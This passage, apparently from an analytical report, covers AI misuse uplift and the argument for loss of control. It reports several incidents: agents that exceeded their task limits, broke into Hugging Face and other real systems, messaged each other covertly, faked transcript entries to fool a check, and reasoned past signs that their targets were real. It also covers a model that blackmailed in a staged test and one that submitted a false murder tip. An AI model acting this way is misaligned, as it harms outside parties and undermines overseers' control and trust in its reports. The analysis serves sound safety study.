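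Models also tried to find people's homes from a week of their Twitter posts, using data from 2010. The best models had a median error of about 20 kilometres, which is enough to identify a metropolitan area but not a house. For 135 of the 1,697 people, at least one of the six models guessed within a kilometre of home. Most of the 135 had mentioned a place such as a university hall or a street. Anthropic thinks the guesses for 23 of them were mostly luck. It limited how the models could search, so an unrestricted user might do better.

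In the weapons tests, models wrote flight software for a simulated drone and improved it after each test flight. The table compares some results for five models, including Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The "hits" columns show how often the drone reached a vehicle.

| Model | Median error, photographs | Median error, posts | Hits, brightly coloured parked car | Hits, all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
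| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 20 km | 70% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 21 km | 53% | 10% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 22 km | 80% | 20% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31 km | 5% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 26 km | 15% | 1.6% |

The models were good at the easiest version of the drone task and poor at realistic ones. When the car was camouflaged, dodged the drone or had decoys around it, the models nearly always missed. They also did poorly when someone interfered with the drone's satellite navigation, which is common in the war in Ukraine. Someone who has a drone but can't program it could get a useful start from the best of these models, but probably not a reliable weapon.

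The ranking of models changes from task to task. Opus 5 was much worse than the two Mythos models at identifying where photographs were taken, but better than both at guiding drones. A model's general reputation is therefore a poor guide to which kind of misuse it would help most.

Anthropic says that it did not measure uplift directly. It considers the results a lower bound, because the models worked without the internet or a human partner. This is reasonable for the programming but less convincing for the weapon as a whole, because a simulation leaves out hardware failures and poor camera images. Anthropic acknowledges that only real test flights could show whether the software works, and that groups would still need materials and manufacturing equipment.

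The tests for finding people need less adjustment because the output is what the user wants. Someone trying to track down a critic does not have to manufacture anything. The main doubt is whether a beginner could tell a correct location from a wrong one that the AI states confidently.

### What do experts estimate?

We can't tell from trials or tests how much more crime to expect. Murray and colleagues tried to estimate this for hacking with the model introduced earlier, which multiplies together the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage they do. Their method is easiest to follow for the one kind of attack on which they consulted human experts.

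Murray and colleagues imagine a ransomware gang of about ten people with about $1 million. The gang attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees by exploiting flaws in software exposed to the internet, and hopes for an average ransom of around $100,000. For each step of the attack, the researchers set a baseline, which is the chance that the step succeeds without useful AI if the previous steps have worked. The table shows four steps for which they give a baseline. The last column, calculated from the baselines, shows how much the gang's overall chance of success would grow if AI made only that step certain to work.

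| Step | Baseline | What mainly stops the gang | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting more powerful access rights | 70% | Well-managed permissions and updates | 1.4 times |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | Networks split into isolated parts | 1.5 times |
| Disabling the victim's systems | 80% | Protected backups and a quick response | 1.25 times |
| Getting paid | About 30% | The victim's finances, backups and policies | 3.3 times |

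Multiplying the four baselines gives 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.11, so about one attempt in nine would complete all four steps. The true figure is lower because the gang also has to get in and complete other steps.

If AI raised the chance of moving to other machines from 65% to 80%, the chance of completing all four steps would rise from 11% to 13%. Even if AI made all three technical steps certain, that chance would be only 30%, because seven in ten victims would still refuse to pay. A much larger increase in harm would have to come from other changes, such as easier entry, more gangs, more attempts or larger ransoms.

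Getting the victim to pay is the step of a ransomware attack with the most room for improvement, but the AI-simulated experts that Murray and colleagues also consulted predicted that AI would hardly help with it. Whether a company pays depends mostly on how much money it has, its backups and its insurer's advice, which a better-written ransom note doesn't change.

The simulated experts were also sceptical that AI helps with moving between machines, arguing that even a very clever AI can't get past a properly isolated part of a network. Zero Energy doesn't quite refute them, since the models there benefited from a badly configured router. But it suggests that their argument depends heavily on the isolation being set up properly. Many supposedly isolated networks may have configuration mistakes that a persistent AI could find.

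Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking problems, ranked by difficulty, to see how the numbers change as AI improves. They asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate each uncertain factor for an AI that could solve problems up to a given difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence. The experts then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. A computer drew thousands of values from these ranges and combined them into a range of yearly losses.

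The experts expected greater losses if AI could solve harder problems. The calculations used two levels of ability. The lower level matched the best AI of late 2025, which solved 55% of one set of problems and 12.5% of the other. The higher level was an AI that could reliably solve even the hardest problems in both sets. GPT-6.2 Astra is probably much closer to the higher level, so the estimates for late 2025 are likely too low for December 2026.

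It is hard to say how much too low the estimates are. The human experts expected far larger increases than the simulated ones did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The two groups mostly agreed about the chance that each step would succeed, but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers. That disagreement is a problem because, according to the argument that AI makes expertise easier to obtain, the number of attackers is what will grow.

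The human estimates have problems too. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, but only nine took part. One of them gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for the same factor, apparently without noticing the baseline. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so even the baselines are based on little data. The breakdown into steps is probably more useful than the totals, because it lets people see which number they disagree about.

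### Who gains most, and at what?

AI probably helps beginners most in hacking, where all the work happens on a computer and the best models can now do much of it alone. Murray and colleagues estimated that, with the AI of late 2025, the largest increase in risk came from amateurs who send deceptive emails. Their estimates came from simulated experts, but they are plausible because writing a personal message to a stranger was among the first things chatbots did well. The Zero Energy result suggests that beginners could also carry out much harder attacks if they can get a similar model without its safeguards.

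In the same estimates, AI also increased the number of small criminal groups attacking small companies, but it made little difference to the number attacking large ones. This suggests that AI made the groups' usual attacks easier more than it helped them move up to richer victims.

Governments already have experts, and the simulated experts estimated that the AI of late 2025 reduced the risk from the most capable state spies by hindering them. This surprising result doesn't deserve much weight, because it came partly from how the simulated experts handled uncertainty. Anthropic's tests suggest instead that a security service that can't read everything it collects gains a great deal from a model that does hours of reading in minutes. The same tool could let a stalker or a small militia do work that once required a team of analysts.

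With conventional weapons, AI probably helps people most when they already have the hardware and need software, as most of the weapons designers in Anthropic's misuse cases did. It helps a beginner without a workshop much less.

In biology, trained scientists are likely to gain more than beginners, because they can recognise bad advice and carry out good advice. Hong and colleagues point to studies in which AI sped up the work of trained researchers. By mid-2025, AI had given the kind of disturbed loner Amodei fears more knowledge but little proven ability in the laboratory. This is the most reassuring finding about uplift, but it is also one of the most likely to be out of date.

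## Why do some expect loss of control, and what evidence is there?

The models that broke into AISI's practice network needed only a goal. That makes them useful to criminals, but some researchers also worry about what such a model might do for someone whose goal is harmless. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Developers are building very capable AI agents that work with little supervision.
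2. Training doesn't reliably give these agents the goals that developers intend.
3. Resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so agents with quite different goals may seek both.
4. People may not notice what an agent is doing, or may be unable to stop it.

If all four premises are true, an AI could do serious harm that nobody chose and that would be hard to stop. The premises don't establish how likely or how severe that harm would be.

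The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio set out one version of the argument for loss of control in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), drawing on over two decades of work in AI safety. He starts from the idea that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle match human intelligence. It would then probably overtake people, because it could run as many copies that share what they learn. Developers already know how to train AI to pursue goals, so Bengio concludes that someone could build a superintelligent AI that does so on its own. The result could be catastrophic if its goals didn't firmly include human welfare. For example, an AI told to fix climate change might design a virus that kills much of humanity, because its instructions were unclear about what counts as harm.

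An AI can know what people want without pursuing it, so the AI in the example could design the virus even though it would surely know that nobody wanted it. Bengio compares AI to corporations. Society wants companies to provide useful things without doing harm, but it gives them a target that is easier to measure, which is profit within the law. Some companies then pollute and pay the fine, or lobby for laws that suit them, even though their managers presumably understand what the public wants.

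The third premise can hold even if nobody programs an AI to fear death. Suppose a shop tells an agent to keep its website online. Extra servers and more passwords would help, and the agent can't do the job at all if someone switches it off. But an agent won't necessarily try to get everything that would be useful to it. Training might teach it to accept being switched off, and an agent with a short, easy task has little to gain from more resources, so the premise is most convincing for long, difficult tasks.

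Bengio accepts that his argument shows only that a dangerous AI could exist. He thinks a person might build one on purpose, and that companies or armies might build one by accident while competing to make more capable agents.

In 2023 Bengio wrote that language models had little or no agency. That is no longer true, so the first premise is now much easier to accept. The current argument also relies less on superintelligence. In October 2026 Archer and Suhendra, two critics of the argument, described the fear that a model "might pursue a benign request with such single-mindedness" that it treats any harmful act as a means to that end. An agent could do this if it were very good at some things and bad at knowing when to stop. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that alignment and security must mature faster than AI's capabilities advance.

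### The blackmail test

Anthropic ran the best-known staged test in 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4. It reported the test in the model's *System Card* (2025), its first to include a detailed assessment of misalignment. In the test, Opus 4 worked at a fictional company and had access to emails suggesting that the company would shut it down and revealing that an executive was having an affair. Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair.

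The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and similar misconduct in as many as 96% of cases. That rate comes from repeated runs of one scenario, so it doesn't mean that Opus 4 would misbehave in 96% of different situations. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

The result is striking because nobody told the model to protect itself. But the researchers had put a threat and a guilty secret in the same inbox, as a novelist might, and a model trained on a lot of fiction could have just continued the story. Anthropic's explanation is similar. The company believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

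If Anthropic is right, the test supports the third premise less strongly than it seems to, because the model may have copied self-preservation from stories without working out that survival would help it achieve anything. In real life, such a threat would be about as harmful to an executive either way.

Gulf News also reports Anthropic's claim that newer models no longer behave this way. This is hard to verify with the same kind of test, because models have learned to recognise it. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in late 2025. Haiku 4.5 often said it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't publish the full results or trust them as a guide to real situations. Good behaviour from a model that recognises a test could mean the model is safe, or only that it behaves well in tests.

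A 2026 follow-up by Anthropic reports substantial progress on the original blackmail scenario but also describes four new kinds of failure. Models altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting as a go-between. These case studies establish that the behaviour is plausible, as Goldstein and Sastry's first stage does for misuse, but they don't show how often it happens.

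### The attack on Hugging Face

The strongest evidence from real events is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. The AI agents involved were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must turn a particular flaw in a program into a working attack. Their instructions allowed them to use only that flaw. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet.

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to attack in the intended way. OpenAI's first statement described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution, but an outside investigation a month later found something stranger.

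Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three found about 1,200 agents, although early coverage had described only one. The agents were all supposed to be working separately, but they had discovered a way to leave each other messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

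Most of the agents were mainly looking in Hugging Face's systems for clues about how to fool an automated check, rather than for the answers, which they had already worked out how to produce. They thought the check would read the record of their work and fail them for not using the permitted flaw. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by handing in their answers.

The breach followed weeks of related incidents inside OpenAI. The table gives the main events.

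| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission during training | An internal team saw some of this |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took control of an internal software store, which then crashed | A 27 June alert led to an inquiry, but staff let the test continue; on 5 July OpenAI took the store offline |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again during new tests | OpenAI didn't detect this at the time |
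| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut the agents out and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Gained wide control of some of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate; it made the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI therefore took eight days from the start of the break-in to detect suspicious activity, and another day to connect it to Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The June alert is the most worrying, because staff investigated it, found agents exchanging messages where they shouldn't have been able to, and still decided the test could continue.

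The damage was larger than the first reports suggested. The agents ran code on 41 workers, which process data in Hugging Face's live systems. They gained administrator access to one group of machines, took credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used an account belonging to another company's customer and got into a program run by a customer of the hosting company Modal. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data.

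### What the agents were trying to do

The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them knew the attack was outside their task. One noted that its user had authorised only the target server. Another explained why it would continue anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At the height of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents using the message board quickly joined in.

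A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to some data because it considered this social engineering. But no agent told a human what was happening, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered doing so.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. About 7% of the transcripts contain small faked entries, which seem to have been experiments. The agents were trying to fool the automated check, and the investigators found little reasoning about hiding anything from people. That is somewhat reassuring, though people also rely on these records to find out what an agent has done.

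Some of this supports the third premise. The agents sought passwords and internet access only because these might help with the task. The evidence on self-preservation counts against it. Many of the agents' joint projects depended on volunteers running experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, so that other agents could learn from the results. One agent with plenty of budget left was persuaded to end its run early. This altruism was arguably more dangerous than selfishness would have been, because it let the agents achieve things that none could have done alone.

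Training probably contributed. Some of the agents that built the July message board came from a model that was being trained while an earlier board was running, so the model may have learned the habit there. One OpenAI researcher also said the company had trained its agents to cooperate in certain situations. If that training contributed, OpenAI taught the agents something useful and they applied it where nobody wanted them to, as the second premise predicts.

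These findings have limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't question the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They caught several of its mistakes and think it probably made others.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and contact between agents. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can reduce a model's tendency to compromise systems in this test by a factor of more than 100. That is good news for ordinary users, but developers have to test models before they know which protections are needed, and in this incident the testing itself caused the harm.

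### Claude's break-ins

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found four break-ins by Claude. In each case, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that internet access had been left on because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The table summarises Anthropic's September account.

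| Model | What it did | How it dealt with signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided it was in a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise |
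| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abandon its task | Anthropic hasn't studied this in depth |

At first Anthropic thought these were mostly honest mistakes, because Claude kept writing that nothing was real. It now thinks it trusted those statements too much. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

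The finding matters for the fourth premise because developers increasingly use AI to monitor AI. When Anthropic ran one of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor classified the setting as simulated because of the model's reasoning and raised no alarm. Other monitors would have flagged the transcript. The early Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August.

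In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In every case the newer models first stated that the setting was simulated. They were right, so it's hard to know what they would have done on the real internet.

Some of these problems came from an internet connection that nobody knew about, but in a similar test AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

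### The false murder tip

Claude's break-ins and the attack on Hugging Face happened in hacking tests, where the testers had asked for some kind of attack. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) covers less dramatic behaviour in other work. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that was supposed to require payment or a token, and got around limits on its own tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the known cases did minimal harm.

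The best-documented case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message the model submitted, which claimed it had seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description.

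Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't prohibited submitting forms in general. Almost any person would have understood that inventing evidence in a murder case was not allowed. This is a small example of why the second premise is plausible, since nobody can list every forbidden act in advance.

The tip did little damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. But the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. A more believable tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person long before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

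Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The false tip doesn't fit that description well, because nothing seems to have blocked the model. It looks more like carelessness about whether a practice task had real consequences. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident its monitoring can catch such cases.

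### Did these AIs go rogue?

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue that neither the blackmail test nor the Hugging Face breach is evidence of rogue AI. Archer is a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra studies computer science and AI alignment at Oxford. They think the idea of a rogue AI is contradictory because it requires a mind intelligent enough to overpower humanity but too stupid to see that its instructions have become absurd.

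Archer and Suhendra think intelligence is general partly because it includes the ability to step back when a plan keeps failing and ask whether it still makes sense. People can do this, but a chess engine can't assess whether a game is worth winning, because it deals only with chess. Archer and Suhendra think language models lack this ability too, and call them "plot extenders" that continue whatever story they have been given. On this view, the incidents show how limited AI still is.

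Parts of the Hugging Face case fit this description well. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist, for tasks that many of them had already recognised as impossible, when a sensible employee would have told someone that the test was broken.

But some agents did ask in their reasoning whether the attack was ethical or within their task, though most of those carried on. Archer and Suhendra could answer that a plot extender would produce such a question simply because it fits the story. That might be right, but then it's unclear what an AI could do that would count as real reflection. The agent that refused to join the attack and the Claude model that stopped when it realised its target was real at least behaved as if they had reflected on what they were doing.

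An intelligence can reflect on harmful instructions and still follow them, though the supposed contradiction also assumes it would reject them. The people behind the spying and extortion in the earlier cases could reflect on their plans, and they went ahead. An AI might likewise understand that its developers would object and continue anyway because its training had rewarded success more than restraint.

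The most practical reply is that the harm doesn't depend on whether the system meant it. An agent that won't stop because it is fixated on a test is as hard to stop as one that hates people. Bengio's definition of a potentially rogue AI refers only to how the system could behave, not to malice or consciousness. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the breach, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026), but Hugging Face still had to shut it out and replace the stolen credentials.

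Still, the agent's goals help predict what it will do next. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test has no reason to continue after the test ends, while one with a lasting goal of its own might behave well for months and wait for a better chance. Archer and Suhendra are therefore right that the incidents shouldn't be taken as proof that agents have lasting goals. But they seem wrong to treat an agent that only aims to pass a test as a sign that the fear of losing control is confused. They accept in any case that these systems pose risks.

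### What the argument leaves out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a different criticism. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risks from AI, such as human extinction, to find out what the papers take for granted. Their database search in September 2024 found 233 results. They removed duplicates and papers that barely discussed the subject, and at least two of them read each remaining paper.

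They found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share of the papers described an out-of-control AI as conscious, self-aware or sentient, sometimes without explaining why it would need to be. Others treated intelligence as a contest between humans and machines, with the Turing test and victories at games as milestones. Few looked at the infrastructure AI depends on, the power of the companies that own it, or how people might respond.

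The criticism about consciousness is fair for those papers, but none of the four premises refers to consciousness, so it doesn't affect them. Bareis and colleagues also searched only peer-reviewed work, which excluded Bengio's essay and the companies' own reports, although they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. They searched almost two years before the Hugging Face breach, when there was much less real AI behaviour to discuss.

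Their point about infrastructure is harder to dismiss. Bengio's argument moves quickly from an AI that is smarter than people to one that people can't control, but even a very intelligent AI needs some means of acting. At OpenAI, what the models could do depended on a shared software store, tens of thousands of agents started at once, and staff who let a suspicious test continue. With better isolation or a different decision on 27 June, the same models might have done no harm outside the company. An argument based only on the AI's goals and intelligence would leave out these conditions.

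Bareis and colleagues also argue that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. This is true of extinction, but less so of the individual premises, because researchers can test whether a model cheats, how long people take to notice, and whether it resists being switched off. Bareis and colleagues recommend moving attention from the worst imaginable outcome to the conditions it would require, which would make good use of these tests.

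### Which premises have support?

The first premise is now hardly in doubt. OpenAI was running agents for days at a time, and there were too many for any human team to have watched closely.

The second premise also has strong support. OpenAI reports that all current leading models sometimes find an unintended way to earn a reward in training, and it has studied the problem for about a decade. Anthropic found more serious misalignment in Mythos 5 than its pre-release checks had indicated, and it couldn't identify a single cause afterwards. However, this evidence supports only a modest version of the premise, that developers can't reliably get agents to respect the limits of a task. It is far from showing that training produces agents that want something terrible.

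Evidence for the third premise is mixed. Agents have repeatedly sought access, passwords and computing power that nobody offered them. The main evidence that they try to stay in operation is the blackmail test, but their behavior in it may owe more to science fiction than to planning. The agents at OpenAI, by contrast, were often willing to sacrifice themselves.

None of the incidents clearly involved a lasting goal of the AI's own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four break-ins. The closest exception is the agent that started the message board at OpenAI. As its budget ran down, it handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which then directed hundreds of others. The project continued after the first agent's involvement ended, but the goal was still to pass the test.

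The fourth premise combines two claims. Delays of eight days, 81 days and about seven months are good evidence that people can fail to notice, but the evidence that they can't stop an agent once they have noticed is much weaker. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, some of them just waited for it to come back. OpenAI had more trouble preventing a recurrence. It dealt with the first message board in early July, but new agents built another within days. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left over from the earlier attacks and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI had reported all versions of the main model family shut down by 23 July, but it found one more and shut it down on 29 July.

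That is slow, but it doesn't mean the system couldn't be shut down. The models ran on computers OpenAI owned or rented, and none is known to have resisted being switched off. Nobody has yet had to stop a highly capable AI that was running on machines outside its developer's control and had a reason to keep going.

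## How do the two accounts differ, and where do they overlap?

In misuse, somebody wants the harm, whereas loss of control can happen without anyone wanting it. Most other differences between the two threat models follow from this, where a threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and what could stop it.

| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harmful goal comes from | A person | The AI's choice of means, or a goal of its own |
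| What is scarce | Skill, until AI supplies it | Oversight |
| Potential sources of harm | Anyone with a motive and a capable model | A few developers' models, each running as many copies |
| What limits the damage | Materials, money, accomplices, arrest, the victim's defences | What the agent can reach, and how soon people notice and stop it |
| Early warning | Suspicious requests, small crimes | An agent that oversteps its task |
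| Would a perfectly obedient model help? | No, and it might make things worse | Mostly, if it does what people mean |

In misuse, the harmful goal is easy to locate because a person has it before the AI gets involved. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended. In loss of control, there may be no harmful goal, only harmful means, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

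AI makes skill more plentiful but oversight scarcer, because every new agent produces more work for people to check. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the oversight problem as a gap:

gap = what AI systems can do − people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them

Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap between them. The size of the gap also matters more than whether it is growing, because a steady gap may already be dangerous, and a growing one may be harmless if the safeguards were much stronger than needed to begin with.

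Anyone with a motive and a capable model is a potential source of misuse, and arresting one person does little about the rest. Loss of control has fewer potential sources, because only a few companies train the most capable models. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes AISI's report on a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from one model, Mythos 5, so fixing that model would presumably have prevented most of them. But every copy of a model shares its flaws, so thousands of agents could make the same mistake on the same day. Open-weight models also weaken the contrast, since anyone who modifies one becomes a new source of loss-of-control risk.

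*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that outside institutions have more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover. Policing, access and people's motives all affect whether someone misuses an AI, whereas the paper's takeover scenario assumes a system too powerful for any institution to constrain. Because this is an assumption, we can infer little from it about the agents of 2026, which people could still cut off from the internet.

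A scale by Stix and colleagues is more useful for these agents. It rates an incident by how badly it affects people and how hard it is to interrupt (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*). A "deviation" is low on both, "bounded" loss of control is severe but easy enough to end, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. The known incidents of 2026 look like deviations, though the Hugging Face break-in is perhaps closer to bounded loss of control.

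The two dangers also have different warning signs. Developers can spot misuse in users' requests, and victims report crimes. When an agent oversteps its task, even a failed attempt may serve as a warning. In the most serious of AISI's cases, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

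This would have looked to the maintainer much like an ordinary con. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats an uncontrolled AI agent as a new category of threat actor and considers how investigators might detect one. Investigators would probably find many of the same traces that a human criminal leaves, and might need the developer's records to tell the two apart.

### Would obedience help?

A perfectly obedient AI would help a thief steal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a misaligned AI is less useful to a criminal, who can't rely on it to carry out a long plan. Making AI more obedient could therefore make serious misuse easier. Their argument concerns future AI that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task, but it also applies to smaller crimes. A better-aligned agent would have saved JadePuffer's decryption key, which would have made the operator a more effective extortionist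 but also allowed the victim to buy the data back.

Obedience helps against loss of control only if the AI follows the meaning of an instruction as well as its words. Uuk and colleagues use a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that separates explicit control, in which the AI follows orders literally, from control in which it works out what people probably want. Literal obedience is unsafe and sometimes impossible, as with the order "Disobey me". Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, mention an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's places. An agent that better understood what its user wanted would have reported that the class was full.

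Whom the model obeys also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* extends the term misalignment to conflicts with the intentions of particular communities or of society as a whole. A model that perfectly obeys its developer gives users less control, because it will refuse to help a thief if the developer has told it to. This protects people from criminal users, but not from a developer or government that wants to do harm.

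Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that an AI aligned with everyone's interests would avoid the problem in theory, but they note that people could later use the same training methods to replace its goals.

### Who set the goal, and who did the work?

Real cases don't divide neatly into two groups. They form a range, depending on who set the goal and who did the work.

| Who set the goal | Who did the work | Case |
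|---|---|---|
| A person, with a harmful goal | Mostly people, with AI advice | Boko Haram's use of chatbots |
| A person, with a harmful goal | An AI agent, nearly all of it | JadePuffer |
| A person, with a harmless goal | An AI agent, by harmful means | The search for Australian health statistics |
| The AI itself | The AI | None outside tests |

Boko Haram's commanders and JadePuffer's operator both meant to do harm, so both cases are misuse. GTG-1002 falls between them in how much the AI did on its own, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps while Claude did most of the rest. As agents do more of the work, their users may understand less of what is happening. JadePuffer's operator probably didn't intend to make the data unrecoverable, so that case also involved some misalignment.

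*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes another kind of misuse that fits the table less well, in which a criminal hijacks someone else's agent. The Binance hackers did something similar with one of the company's internal AI tools.

The agents in the Australian case were doing a routine task, although the case sounds like an attack on a health service. According to Transluce's account, quoted in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (Schneier, 2026), they were looking for the government's average cost per person for skin medicines in different parts of Victoria. When the website's firewall blocked a download, an agent tested whether the site would run code from an outsider, and the firewall blocked that too. The agents then fetched the file, which was already public, piece by piece from a pre-production server, where organisations try out changes before publishing them.

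*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) blames misaligned agents for this year's attempts to hack government websites and outside companies. Schneier thinks the press has exaggerated such incidents and objects to calling everything an agent does off-script "hacking". These views are compatible. The agents in Australia were misaligned, because they got around controls they should have respected, but they exposed no private data in the incident Transluce describes.

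Only tests offer evidence of an AI pursuing a goal of its own, and that evidence is ambiguous. The blackmail test is the best known. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) recounts a harsher scenario from the same line of research, in which an executive was trapped in a room that was getting colder and running out of oxygen, and the agent often failed to report the emergency. The researchers who designed the scenario called it highly improbable. In many of these tests, the agent was also defending a goal that people had given it when the fictional company deployed it.

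Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence for loss of control, not its probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. Such grounds may never exist for the most dangerous abilities, because researchers can't responsibly test them under fully realistic conditions.

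Some of the ratings may already be out of date. Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence leaned slightly against models understanding their own situation, but newer models often recognise when someone is testing them.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* suggests how cases with harmless goals could lead to something worse. If developers hand AI research over to AI agents, misaligned agents could pass on their misalignment by influencing their successors' training. The successors might then have harmful goals that no person gave them. This is a forecast, but developers already use AI for a growing share of their research.

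### Harm that nobody notices

Schneier's November 2026 essay, *AI doesn't have to go rogue to break the world*, is mainly about AI that is given a harmless goal and reaches it by harmful means. He defines a hack broadly, as something that a system permits but its designers neither expected nor wanted, so tax loopholes and gerrymandering both count. One example, which broke no rules and involved no malice, is an AI in a simulated football game that learned to kick the ball out of play so that the opposing goalkeeper had to throw it back in and leave the goal undefended.

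Schneier expects AI to find similar tricks in financial regulations and politics, because people never state every condition when they ask for something. Someone who asks a colleague for coffee doesn't have to say not to snatch a stranger's cup. An AI may not share that understanding, and a more capable AI will find more ways to exploit what the request left out.

He still thinks, as he did in 2021, that this is worse than deliberate misuse because it may go unnoticed. He has a point, since nobody can confess to a trick they didn't know about. But if no one is trying to hide it, an auditor who looked might find it more easily than a deliberate fraud. However, a company making money from the trick has little reason to look.

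An accident of this kind can also turn into misuse. Suppose a bank's agent raises profits through a loophole that harms customers, which nobody at the bank intended at first. If the managers discover the loophole and keep using it, the harm becomes deliberate, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

Schneier's ranking is less settled than the essay suggests. He gave the talk behind the essay in August, and on 30 September he wrote that he was "much more worried" about human hackers with AI than about AI acting autonomously. He may have meant only attacks on computers, whereas the essay also covers tax, finance and politics, where a harmful trick leaves no obvious sign of a break-in. That would reconcile the two statements, but Schneier doesn't offer this explanation.

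### Is the real danger the knowledge?

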